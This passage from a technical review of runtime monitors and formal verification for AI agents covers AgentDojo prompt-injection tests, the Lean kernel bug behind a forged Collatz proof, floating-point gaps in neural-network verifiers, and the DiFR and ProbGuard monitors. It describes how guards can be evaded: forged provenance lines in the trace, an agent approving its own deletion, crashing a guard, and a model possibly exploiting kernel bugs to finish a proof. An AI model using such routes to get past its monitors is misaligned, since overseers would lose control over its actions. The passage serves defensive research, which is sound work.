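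None of the three attack collections records the time of each call, so they can't be used to test a 24-hour limit. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs. In one, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and reported a violation for the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the logic can express such a limit, but not how often real agents would break it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that MonPoly supports time limits directly, while DejaVu needs an extension to handle them.

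### Rules about where the data came from

The recordings do contain some provenance. In one harmless AgentDojo run, the agent reads an invoice, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier whose account number appears in them. In an attack, it makes the same three calls but pays an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email. A rule can separate these cases by flagging a payment only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data:

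```
transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)
```

A similar rule for office tasks flags an email only if its recipient has not appeared in a directory or contact field.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown recipient (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any email or sharing (office) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (office) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

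The provenance rules cause far fewer false alarms and miss only a few more attacks. But if 1% of banking runs were successful attacks, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from about 1.8% to 2.9%. There were also only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. Pooling recordings from many models gave 700 harmless banking runs, and the provenance rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged. It could not have flagged any new ones, because it only adds a condition to the general rule. The pooled runs also repeat the same small set of tasks.

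### Falsified provenance

An attacker who can write text that the agent reads may also be able to write into the monitor's trace. Kekatos and colleagues took each attack that the provenance rules had flagged and added one line giving the attacker's account or address in the format of a genuine record. This made the recipient count as known in 94.0% of the 403 banking attacks and 99.0% of the 203 office attacks, so the rules no longer flagged them. The same information in an ordinary sentence had no effect. The test involved no language model, so it measured only the effect on the monitor.

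The repair is to trust a value only if it came back in response to a lookup that the agent actually made:

known(p) ↔ ◆(lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p))

Here t identifies the lookup, and ○ means "at the next step". A planted line isn't the answer to any lookup, so it no longer makes a recipient known. With this definition, none of the forged lines worked, and the rules flagged the same numbers of attacks and harmless runs as before.

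Kekatos and colleagues point out that the repair doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup or can forge the lookup itself. The repair also depends on which calls count as lookups. If reading the inbox counted, a forged line inside an email would arrive as the answer to a real call. The banking rule also accepts anyone who has previously sent the user money, so an attacker might be able to become a known payee without forging anything, by sending the user one cent.

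The original and repaired rules gave identical results on recordings without forged lines, so a test without an attacker who targets the monitor can't show which are safe to use.

### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future recordings include twelve fields for every event. The table groups the fields by the kind of condition a rule can check with them.

| Fields | Conditions they allow a rule to check |
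|---|---|
| `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | What the call does, and to what or whom |
| `actor`, `approval_id` | Who acted, and which approval covers the action |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | Whether an approval is recent, or a contact is older than the session |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from, and whether to trust that source |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | What the action changed |

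The deletion rule needs the action, the object, the approval and the times. It also needs the actor, because otherwise an agent could approve its own deletion, as in the STAC attack with `confirm_for_deletion`. The software that runs the tools has all this information when it carries out a call, so recording it takes little extra work. That software should write the record, because an approval that the agent can write for itself isn't evidence that the user approved. Even a complete record can't be used to test approvals if the user never has a chance to give one.

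### What replay cannot show

Replaying a recording allows many rules to be tested on the same behaviour, but the behaviour can't change in response to the rules. If a guard had blocked a payment, the agent might have asked the user for approval, found another way to send the money or given up. The 29.3% firing rate on harmless runs therefore measures how often a guard would have interfered, not how many tasks would have failed. The 70.1% detection rate doesn't mean a guard would have prevented 70.1% of the attacks. An attacker who knew the rules could also have chosen different calls.

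In experiments with live agents, the way a guard responded to violations affected how well the agents followed the required procedure. Elkoussy and Perez enforced rules about the order and content of tool calls on seven language models. In one setting, the guard blocked a call that broke a rule and gave a warning, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Five of the models followed the procedure better than without a guard, while two strong models did slightly worse. In a stricter setting, the guard ended the run after repeated violations. Four of the models had their worst results of the three settings here, because the agents had no chance to recover from their mistakes.

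## Where do deployed systems depart from what was proved about them?

Guards are software, and some, including Tether, VeriPhy and the core of *Agenra*, have machine-checked proofs. Failures in other verified programs show the limits of such proofs. Apart from the physical divergence that ModelPlex monitors detect, the documented failures have four main causes: rounding in computer arithmetic, unverified code around the verified part, theorems that cover less than people think, and errors in the program that checks the proofs.

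### Sums that depend on the order

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again. Calculated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 therefore gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives the exact answer, 1.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the machine handles at once, and it can vary from run to run. A verifier for neural networks tries to prove that a network is robust, meaning that every input within a small distance of a given one gets the same label. For example, it might prove that no slight change to the pixels can make the network label a handwritten 3 as an 8. The proof typically ignores the order of the additions because it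 treats the network as a function on real numbers, calculated exactly.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two standards for a verifier. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce with its actual hardware and software.

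Like VeriPhy, many verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by replacing each number with an interval that must contain the exact value. Suppose such a verifier calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right. Every step is exact, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. It contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a deployed network outputs if it adds the 1 before subtracting. If the verifier had used the network's order, its first step would have given an interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and its final interval, from 0 to 2, would have contained both answers.

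Szász and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a machine may add numbers in any order, there are always inputs and orders for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. A verifier could avoid this by finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard.

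One test of existing verifiers used a network that reads handwritten digits, modified so that its behaviour depended on how it was run. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version, running on a graphics processor, scored 98.11% when it received images in batches of ten and 0.11% when it received them one at a time. The table gives the results for eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on the modified networks.

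| What changed the network's behaviour | Set-ups that failed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Precision of the arithmetic | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so its row describes an order of operations that a machine could use but that they did not observe. All of these networks were also built to deceive. The results matter most to someone who accepts a network from an outsider because it passed a verifier.

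Networks that nobody has tampered with can also depart from their proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two networks and looked for images that the networks misclassified even though a verifier had ruled such images out. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. They chose starting images for which the verifier's proof only just succeeded, so these results don't give a failure rate for ordinary inputs.

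An obvious remedy is to leave a margin, for example by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has shown that the errors are smaller than the margin. Three other remedies could support a proof:

- A network can use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step and has a known limit on its rounding error.
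- Designers can restrict the weights and intermediate values so that every exact result is a multiple of some step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding recovers the exact result. With a step of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.004, a computed value of 0.313 must stand for 0.31.
- The deployed network can always add in the same order, and the verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding.

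The last remedy ties the proof to one environment, so changing the software library or batch size may require a new proof. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. Jia and Rinard recommend at least stating which implementations a verifier's results apply to.

### Unverified code around the proof

lean-zip is a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A Claude agent, which did not know that the code was verified, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours.

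In 105.8 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested close to 2^64 bytes of memory, a size calculation overflowed and the runtime set aside only about 23 bytes, so the program could write past the end of that memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which has no theorems proved about it. That code used the size stated in the header without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make it request more memory than the computer had.

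The absence of memory errors is impressive for a program of this kind, but it is little evidence about the theorem. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. The agent gave much of the credit to Lean's type system, which also protects Lean code that has no theorems. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would supply a malformed file.

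Earlier studies of verified software found a similar pattern. According to kirancodes.me, Yang and colleagues tested the verified C compiler CompCert in 2011 and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code connecting the systems to their surroundings, but none in the verified protocols.

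According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographic library libcrux contains an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that some machines lack. The substitute passed the wrong arguments, so the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two kinds of computer. Tests on a machine that has the instruction would not have run the faulty code.

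In a related component, the verified decryption code correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but an unverified wrapper responded to the error by crashing the program. The file already contained the right response, but it was commented out. Another of the developers' libraries numbered its messages with a counter that ran out after about 4.3 billion messages. The program would then have stopped in the build that programmers use for testing, but in the build that users receive, the counter silently returned to zero, which can expose the contents of messages. Symbolic Software is a harsh critic of the developers, but its findings concern specific code that others can inspect.

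### Theorems that prove less than announced

SP1 Hypercube lets one computer prove to others that it has run a program correctly. It imitates a processor that uses RISC-V, a public standard for machine instructions. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. The table shows what was wrong with the other 11.

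| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem | 3 |
| Unfinished proof | 6, of which 4 also used the wrong specification |
| Assumptions that contradict each other | 1 |
| An assumption that excludes valid inputs | 1 |

The last row contains the only case with a known bug in the software. The instruction JALR adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address, so a binary sum of 1001 gives a jump to 1000. SP1 didn't set the last digit to zero, and it rejected any sum that wasn't a multiple of 4. The theorem also assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover a sum of 1001. SP1 failed a test of this case in the public RISC-V test suite. The bug could not make anyone accept a false result, but it could crash SP1 on a valid program. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

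For the instruction with contradictory assumptions, a copying error had produced a theorem that applied only if a certain value was both 0 and 1. This is impossible, so the theorem was true whatever the instruction did, and Lean correctly accepted it. Someone later repaired the theorem, and the instruction turned out to be correct. The four wrong specifications described loading one byte, although the instructions load two or four. Alex Hicks found these errors by having a language model list each theorem's assumptions and conclusion and compare them with the RISC-V standard.

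A proof may also fail to cover a deployed system because of the system's configuration or version. The SP1 proofs assume that an optional memory protection feature is off, so they don't cover a deployment that turns it on. Gunton notes that the published proofs don't record which version of SP1 they describe, and recommends rebuilding them after every change to the code they cover.

### A forged proof that passed two checkers

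Lean's kernel checks finished proofs. If the kernel is correct, errors in the much larger software that helps people write proofs cannot make a false theorem pass. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whether a simple procedure reaches 1 from every starting number. The kernel accepted the disproof and reported no unproved assumptions, and an independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted it.

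De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this could happen. Three conditions had to hold:

- The kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions.
- A program running inside Lean sent such a definition straight to the kernel. The usual route would have caught the error.
- The copy of nanoda was a week old. It had an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed, and the forged proof exploited both bugs together.

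A mathematician would be very unlikely to meet these conditions by accident, so the danger comes from proofs by untrusted authors. In the public advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same flaw to make Lean accept 0 = 1 at its strictest setting, and pointed out that a victim might run the malicious code just by building a project that depends on it. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the forgery appeared so soon after nanoda's bug was reported, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

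Kiran Gopinathan traced the flaw and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. They released the corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day (Lean, 2026). VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected.

The episode raised the question of whether a second checker is worth having. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) said its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, De Moura gave some evidence to the contrary. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs mostly make different mistakes, but not how often nanoda would catch a false proof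 that someone relied on, because Selsam was searching for faults. By contrast, a third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's flaw because its developer had copied the design of that part from the kernel.

The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list five kernel fixes for soundness problems, including the one behind the Collatz forgery, and a sixth for a possible problem. Two of the five problems affected users of comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reported that a few lines of nonsense could appear in Lean as a checked proof. The error was in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, not in the kernel, and Ilunga's team found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

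By October the developers had made rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a standard model of set theory, if set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

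The official kernel checked that consistency proof, so con-leche's guarantee still depends partly on the program it is meant to back up. It also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where lean-zip's fuzzers had found an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so a false proof would probably not pass both versions.

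Checking a proof with extra kernels doesn't close the specification gap. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before drawing conclusions from it.

### Which parts of a guard need independent checks?

Tether's trusted base contains almost everything that failed in these cases: a proof checker, a compiler, a runtime, and unverified code that translates a command's system calls into abstract actions. These parts differ in how easily an attacker can reach them. The proof checker runs only before deployment, on proofs the guard's developers chose. The translation code and the runtime process new input from the agent every time it acts, and an attacker may have influenced that input.

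| Part of the trusted base | Does it process the agent's input? | Useful independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Code that translates commands or tool calls | Yes | Fuzzing, and comparison with known correct translations |
| Runtime and compiler | Yes | Fuzzing, and a second build with a different compiler |
| Solver, if the guard uses one | Yes | A separate check of each answer |
| Statements of the theorems | No | A reader who didn't write them, and tests from an outside source |
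| Proof checker | No | Up-to-date checkers with separately written code |

The translation code probably deserves the most effort. It is usually unverified, it has to handle whatever the agent sends, and testers found bugs in the comparable code in lean-zip and CompCert. Tether's own tests also support this, because the successful attacks on its first version exploited gaps in the tracing. In VeriPhy, the corresponding code is the six external functions that read the sensors and drive the motors.

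A crash in this code could be as serious as a wrong decision. If the agent's software carries out a tool call whenever the guard fails to respond, an attacker who can crash the guard can disable the check, which violates Anderson's requirement that nobody can bypass it. If the software waits for explicit permission, the same crash only stops the agent's work. This is safer, but an attacker could still use a bug like the one in lean-zip's header reader to shut down a business that depends on the agent.

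Numerical errors are easier to avoid in a guard than in a neural network because a guard does much less arithmetic. Suppose a guard uses 64-bit floating-point numbers to enforce a daily cap of $0.60, and the agent proposes transfers of $0.10, $0.20 and $0.30. In that order, the computed total is slightly more than 0.6, so the guard blocks the last transfer. In the reverse order, the total is exactly the computer's value for 0.6, so the guard allows all three. Counting in whole cents removes the problem. A proof might not have revealed it. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.0, Lean's floating-point numbers previously had no logical content, so a theorem could not describe the results of calculations with them.

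Some guards, including Agent-C, query an SMT solver on every tool call, which makes the solver part of the trusted base at run time. Solvers can have soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. A rule about refunds wouldn't use finite field arithmetic, but another part of cvc5 could contain a similar mistake. Before allowing a call, Agent-C could guard against such bugs by using a short program to evaluate the rule on the trace the solver finds. A wrong refusal would be harder to detect, but it would only block a call that should have been allowed.

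The SP1 case suggests that developers can test a theorem with little work by looking for at least one realistic situation that satisfies all of its assumptions. For a guard, they could take one tool call that the policy should allow and one that it should block, and confirm that the theorem applies to both. In SP1, this test would have exposed the assumption that a value was both 0 and 1, but not the missing step in JALR, because most jumps satisfy the JALR theorem's assumption. Exposing that step took a test suite written from the public standard, without reference to SP1's code or proofs.

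Rechecking the proofs with several kernels is also worthwhile, since it takes little effort and doesn't slow the guard. It matters most when the developers didn't write the proofs themselves. A language model helped write Tether's proofs, and models have become good at finding kernel bugs. A model might exploit such a bug to finish a proof, even without aiming to weaken the guard.

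## How can a departure be detected while the system runs?

People found the faults in lean-zip and SP1 by testing the software or reading its theorems closely. A monitor can check for such faults continuously, but it needs something to compare the running system with. The table lists four options for software and learned components.

| What the monitor compares the system with | Typical use | A departure it can miss |
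|---|---|---|
| An executable specification | Software with exact outputs | A mistake that the specification shares |
| A trusted copy of the same AI model | A language model served to users | A fault in requests that nobody checks |
| A neural network's activity on its training data | Image classification | A wrong answer to a familiar-looking input |
| A probabilistic model of past behaviour | AI agents | A change that the model's states don't capture |

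### Running the specification beside the software

If the specification is a program, a monitor can give it the same inputs as the real system and compare the outputs. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (Chupilko and Kamkin, 2013) applies this to hardware design. Many hardware companies already write a software version of a new design to explore its architecture, and they can reuse it as the specification.

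The reference is usually simpler than the real design, so it may produce events in a different order or at slightly different times. Requiring identical outputs would therefore cause false alarms. Engineers instead specify which events may occur in a different order and how much earlier or later each may occur. Suppose the reference writes A at time 10 and B at time 12, and each write may be up to 3 units early or late. A design that writes B at 11 and A at 13 passes if the two writes are independent, but fails if A must come first. If an engineer wrongly marks them as independent, the monitor will miss an ordering fault. Chupilko and Kamkin report using the method successfully in several industrial projects, all on simulated designs.

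The comparison is simpler for Cedar, the access-control language behind Amazon's agent platform, because every decision is either "allow" or "deny". Cedar's developers wrote an executable formal model and proved properties of it, but they wrote the production code separately, in Rust. They compare the two using differential random testing, which runs both programs on randomly generated policies and requests and reports any difference. For parts of Cedar that have no formal model, they test general properties.

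*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the validator, which checks policies before use. The two kinds of testing helped find another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. This is good evidence that a proof about a formal model leaves bugs for testing to find, even when the same team carefully writes both the model and the implementation.

Cedar's developers run these tests during development. A company could also use the two programs as a monitor by sending both a sample of its real requests, which would cover combinations that a random generator rarely produces. Neither approach can detect a mistake that both programs share, such as treating an expired permission as valid, because their answers would still match. The Lean checker lean4lean missed the kernel's flaw for the same reason.

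### Three faults that evaluations missed

No short program specifies what a large language model should answer, but engineers can still check whether the model answering users is the one they evaluated. The two could differ if a provider quantized the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save memory) or ran it with the wrong settings.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first, a routing error, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 5 August, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the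 router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault involved rounding. Different parts of the system calculated at different precisions and could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper compiler bug. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

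Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Benchmarks are also poor at detecting a fault that affects few requests. At 0.8% of requests, the routing error would have lowered a score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if it had ruined every answer it affected. On a test of 500 questions with a score of 80%, chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 points.

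Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so user complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

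### Comparing each token with a trusted copy

A more direct check is to repeat a request on a trusted copy of the AI model and compare the answers. They usually don't match exactly, because the order of additions can vary between runs and affects the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

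A language model normally also chooses its tokens partly at random. A common method gives each possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value, called a seed, determines all the random numbers. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token.

The verifier calculates the totals for each position in the provider's answer. The DiFR score is the verifier's highest total minus the total for the token the provider returned. The table gives an invented example.

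| Token | Score | Random number | Total | DiFR score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| red | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| seven | −3.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 | 5.0 |

Rounding could explain "red", because the two highest totals are almost equal, but it is very unlikely to explain "seven". The verifier limits the effect of extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with the average for outputs known to be correct. It can process a whole answer at once, which is faster than generating one, and it only needs to check a sample of the traffic.

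Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models, and the table shows how well the method detected four faults in the most difficult one, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.9776 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
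| Stored context in 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Slightly too much randomness | 0.5284 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The last fault was hard to detect because the verifier had to accept the normal differences between several hardware setups. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

A second version of the method compares a compressed record of the model's internal activity. It detected the 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it requires the provider to send extra data. It also can't show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the correct model on it and send a valid record.

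In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the token method to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Groq's outputs were close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the lower precision it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider is running something different from the reference, but not that its answers are worse.

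The verifier needs the model's weights, so for a closed model such as Claude, only the developer or someone it trusts can run the check. The developer also has to check traffic from every group of servers, because a check confined to correctly routed requests would have missed Anthropic's first fault. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation could remove the statistical uncertainty, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

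### Inputs unlike the training data

A network can run as its developers intended and still receive an input that their evidence doesn't cover. Robustness proofs for neural networks, for example, apply only within a small distance of a given input. A monitor could measure that distance directly, but almost every new photograph would be too far from the verified ones, so the monitor would raise an alarm almost constantly.

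Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020), in *Outside the Box*, use a looser test based on activity inside the network. After training, they run the training images through the network again and record each neuron's output in selected layers. They group similar records within each class, and the lowest and highest values of each neuron in a group define a box. At run time, the monitor checks whether a new image's values fall inside a box for the class the network chose.

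Suppose a network recognises stop signs, and the monitor checks two neurons. In one group of training images, the first neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second from 1.1 to 1.6. A new image with values of 0.5 and 1.3 passes. An image with values of 0.5 and 2.4 triggers a warning, even if the network classifies it as a stop sign with high confidence.

The grouping matters because a single box can contain a lot of empty space. If half of the images have values near (0, 0) and the other half near (5, 5), one box around all of them also includes (0, 5), which resembles none of them. Two small boxes, one around each half, exclude it. Designers can also enlarge the boxes to reduce false warnings, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

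Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on some classes from standard image collections and then showing them images from other classes. The results are evidence that the monitor can detect new kinds of object, but inputs can be unsuitable in other ways.

Later work made the boxes more reliable. A tiny change to a training image can push a neuron just outside its recorded range and cause a false warning. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), Cheng calculates the most extreme values that small changes to the training images could produce and builds the monitor from those, so such changes provably can't trigger a warning. In *Into the Unknown* (2021), Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger add a person who labels the inputs that cause warnings, so that the monitor and the network can learn new classes.

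The network may still be wrong about an input inside a box, because the boxes record which values occurred in training, not where a property holds. An attacker can look for an image that the network misclassifies and that keeps every monitored neuron within its usual range. Cheng's guarantee prevents some false warnings, but it doesn't limit how many bad inputs the monitor misses.

### Predicting where an agent is heading

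It is often useful to compare an AI agent's current situation with how earlier runs developed from similar ones. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor that does this in order to warn before the agent breaks a rule, such as those in AgentSpec. An earlier version of the paper called the monitor Pro2Guard.

One of ProbGuard's examples is a household robot that may spend at most 10 minutes outside the kitchen when the stove is on. Experts choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%. The designer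 can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that those missing from the recordings do not get a probability of zero.

The states and probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. To see how the prediction works, suppose that the stove is on and the probabilities are as follows:

| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
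| In the kitchen | Task finished, stove off | 0.8 |
| In the kitchen | Out of the kitchen | 0.2 |
| Out of the kitchen | In the kitchen | 0.7 |
| Out of the kitchen | Away too long | 0.3 |

Let k be the probability that the robot will eventually stay away too long if it is now in the kitchen, and let o be the same probability if it is now outside. Then:

k = 0.2o

o = 0.7k + 0.3

Substituting the first equation into the second gives o = 0.14o + 0.3, so o is about 0.35 and k about 0.07. The robot's chance of remaining safe is therefore about 93% in the kitchen and 65% outside. If the designer requires at least 90%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, but if 50% is enough, it doesn't intervene in either state.

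Given enough recorded runs, the method guarantees that the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun calculate that the household robots need between 530 and 100,000 runs. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being monitored, needs 185 to 1,016. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the monitors they tested. Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 means that when the estimate is 93%, the true probability could be 83%, which is below the required 90%.

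The guarantee also assumes that the states contain everything that affects the future. A robot that has left the kitchen to fetch an ingredient will probably return sooner than one that has gone to carry shopping. If no condition distinguishes the two cases, they share a state and get the same prediction. Adding conditions helps, but each one can double the number of states, and the monitor then needs more data.

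In the household tests, an agent based on GPT-4o mini carried out tasks in a simulator. The monitor either stopped the agent when the estimated chance of staying safe was too low, or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
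| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

When ProbGuard stopped the agent at the strictest setting, it prevented most unsafe outcomes but also most of the agent's work. Warnings gave a better balance between safety and work completed, but the agent could ignore them, so ProbGuard does not enforce safety in this mode.

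Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation, and it gave a warning before every one. At the 30% setting, it raised no false alarms on the safe drives they tested, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than a second ahead, and the check takes about 0.1 seconds. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at the 70% setting, but there ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

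Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. ProbGuard is designed to predict further ahead, but its longer predictions warrant caution, mainly because there are only 30 recorded runs per scenario.

### When the monitor's own checks are uncertain

ProbGuard assumes that software can determine which state the agent is in. Software can easily determine the state of a stove, but a detector for a condition such as "the message contains personal information" sometimes makes mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation when the checks have known error rates.

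Detectors' errors may occur together. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of the messages that contain personal information, and a leak requires both to miss the same message. If the errors are independent, both detectors miss 0.04% of such messages. If they always miss the same messages, the rate is 2%, which is 50 times as high. The safe limit is therefore 2%, since the rate can't be higher however the errors are related. Solko-Breslin and colleagues find such limits for whole policies, and report a better balance of security and useful work than earlier methods on benchmarks for agents that use tools or a terminal. The limits are valid only if the detectors' error rates are correct, and an attacker can raise a detector's error rate by writing messages to fool it.

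### Updating the model during the run

An agent's behaviour can change after deployment, for example when its developer switches to a new language model. ProbGuard's Markov chain doesn't change during use, so its predictions would then describe the old agent. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that updates its probabilities after every step. The monitor uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action.

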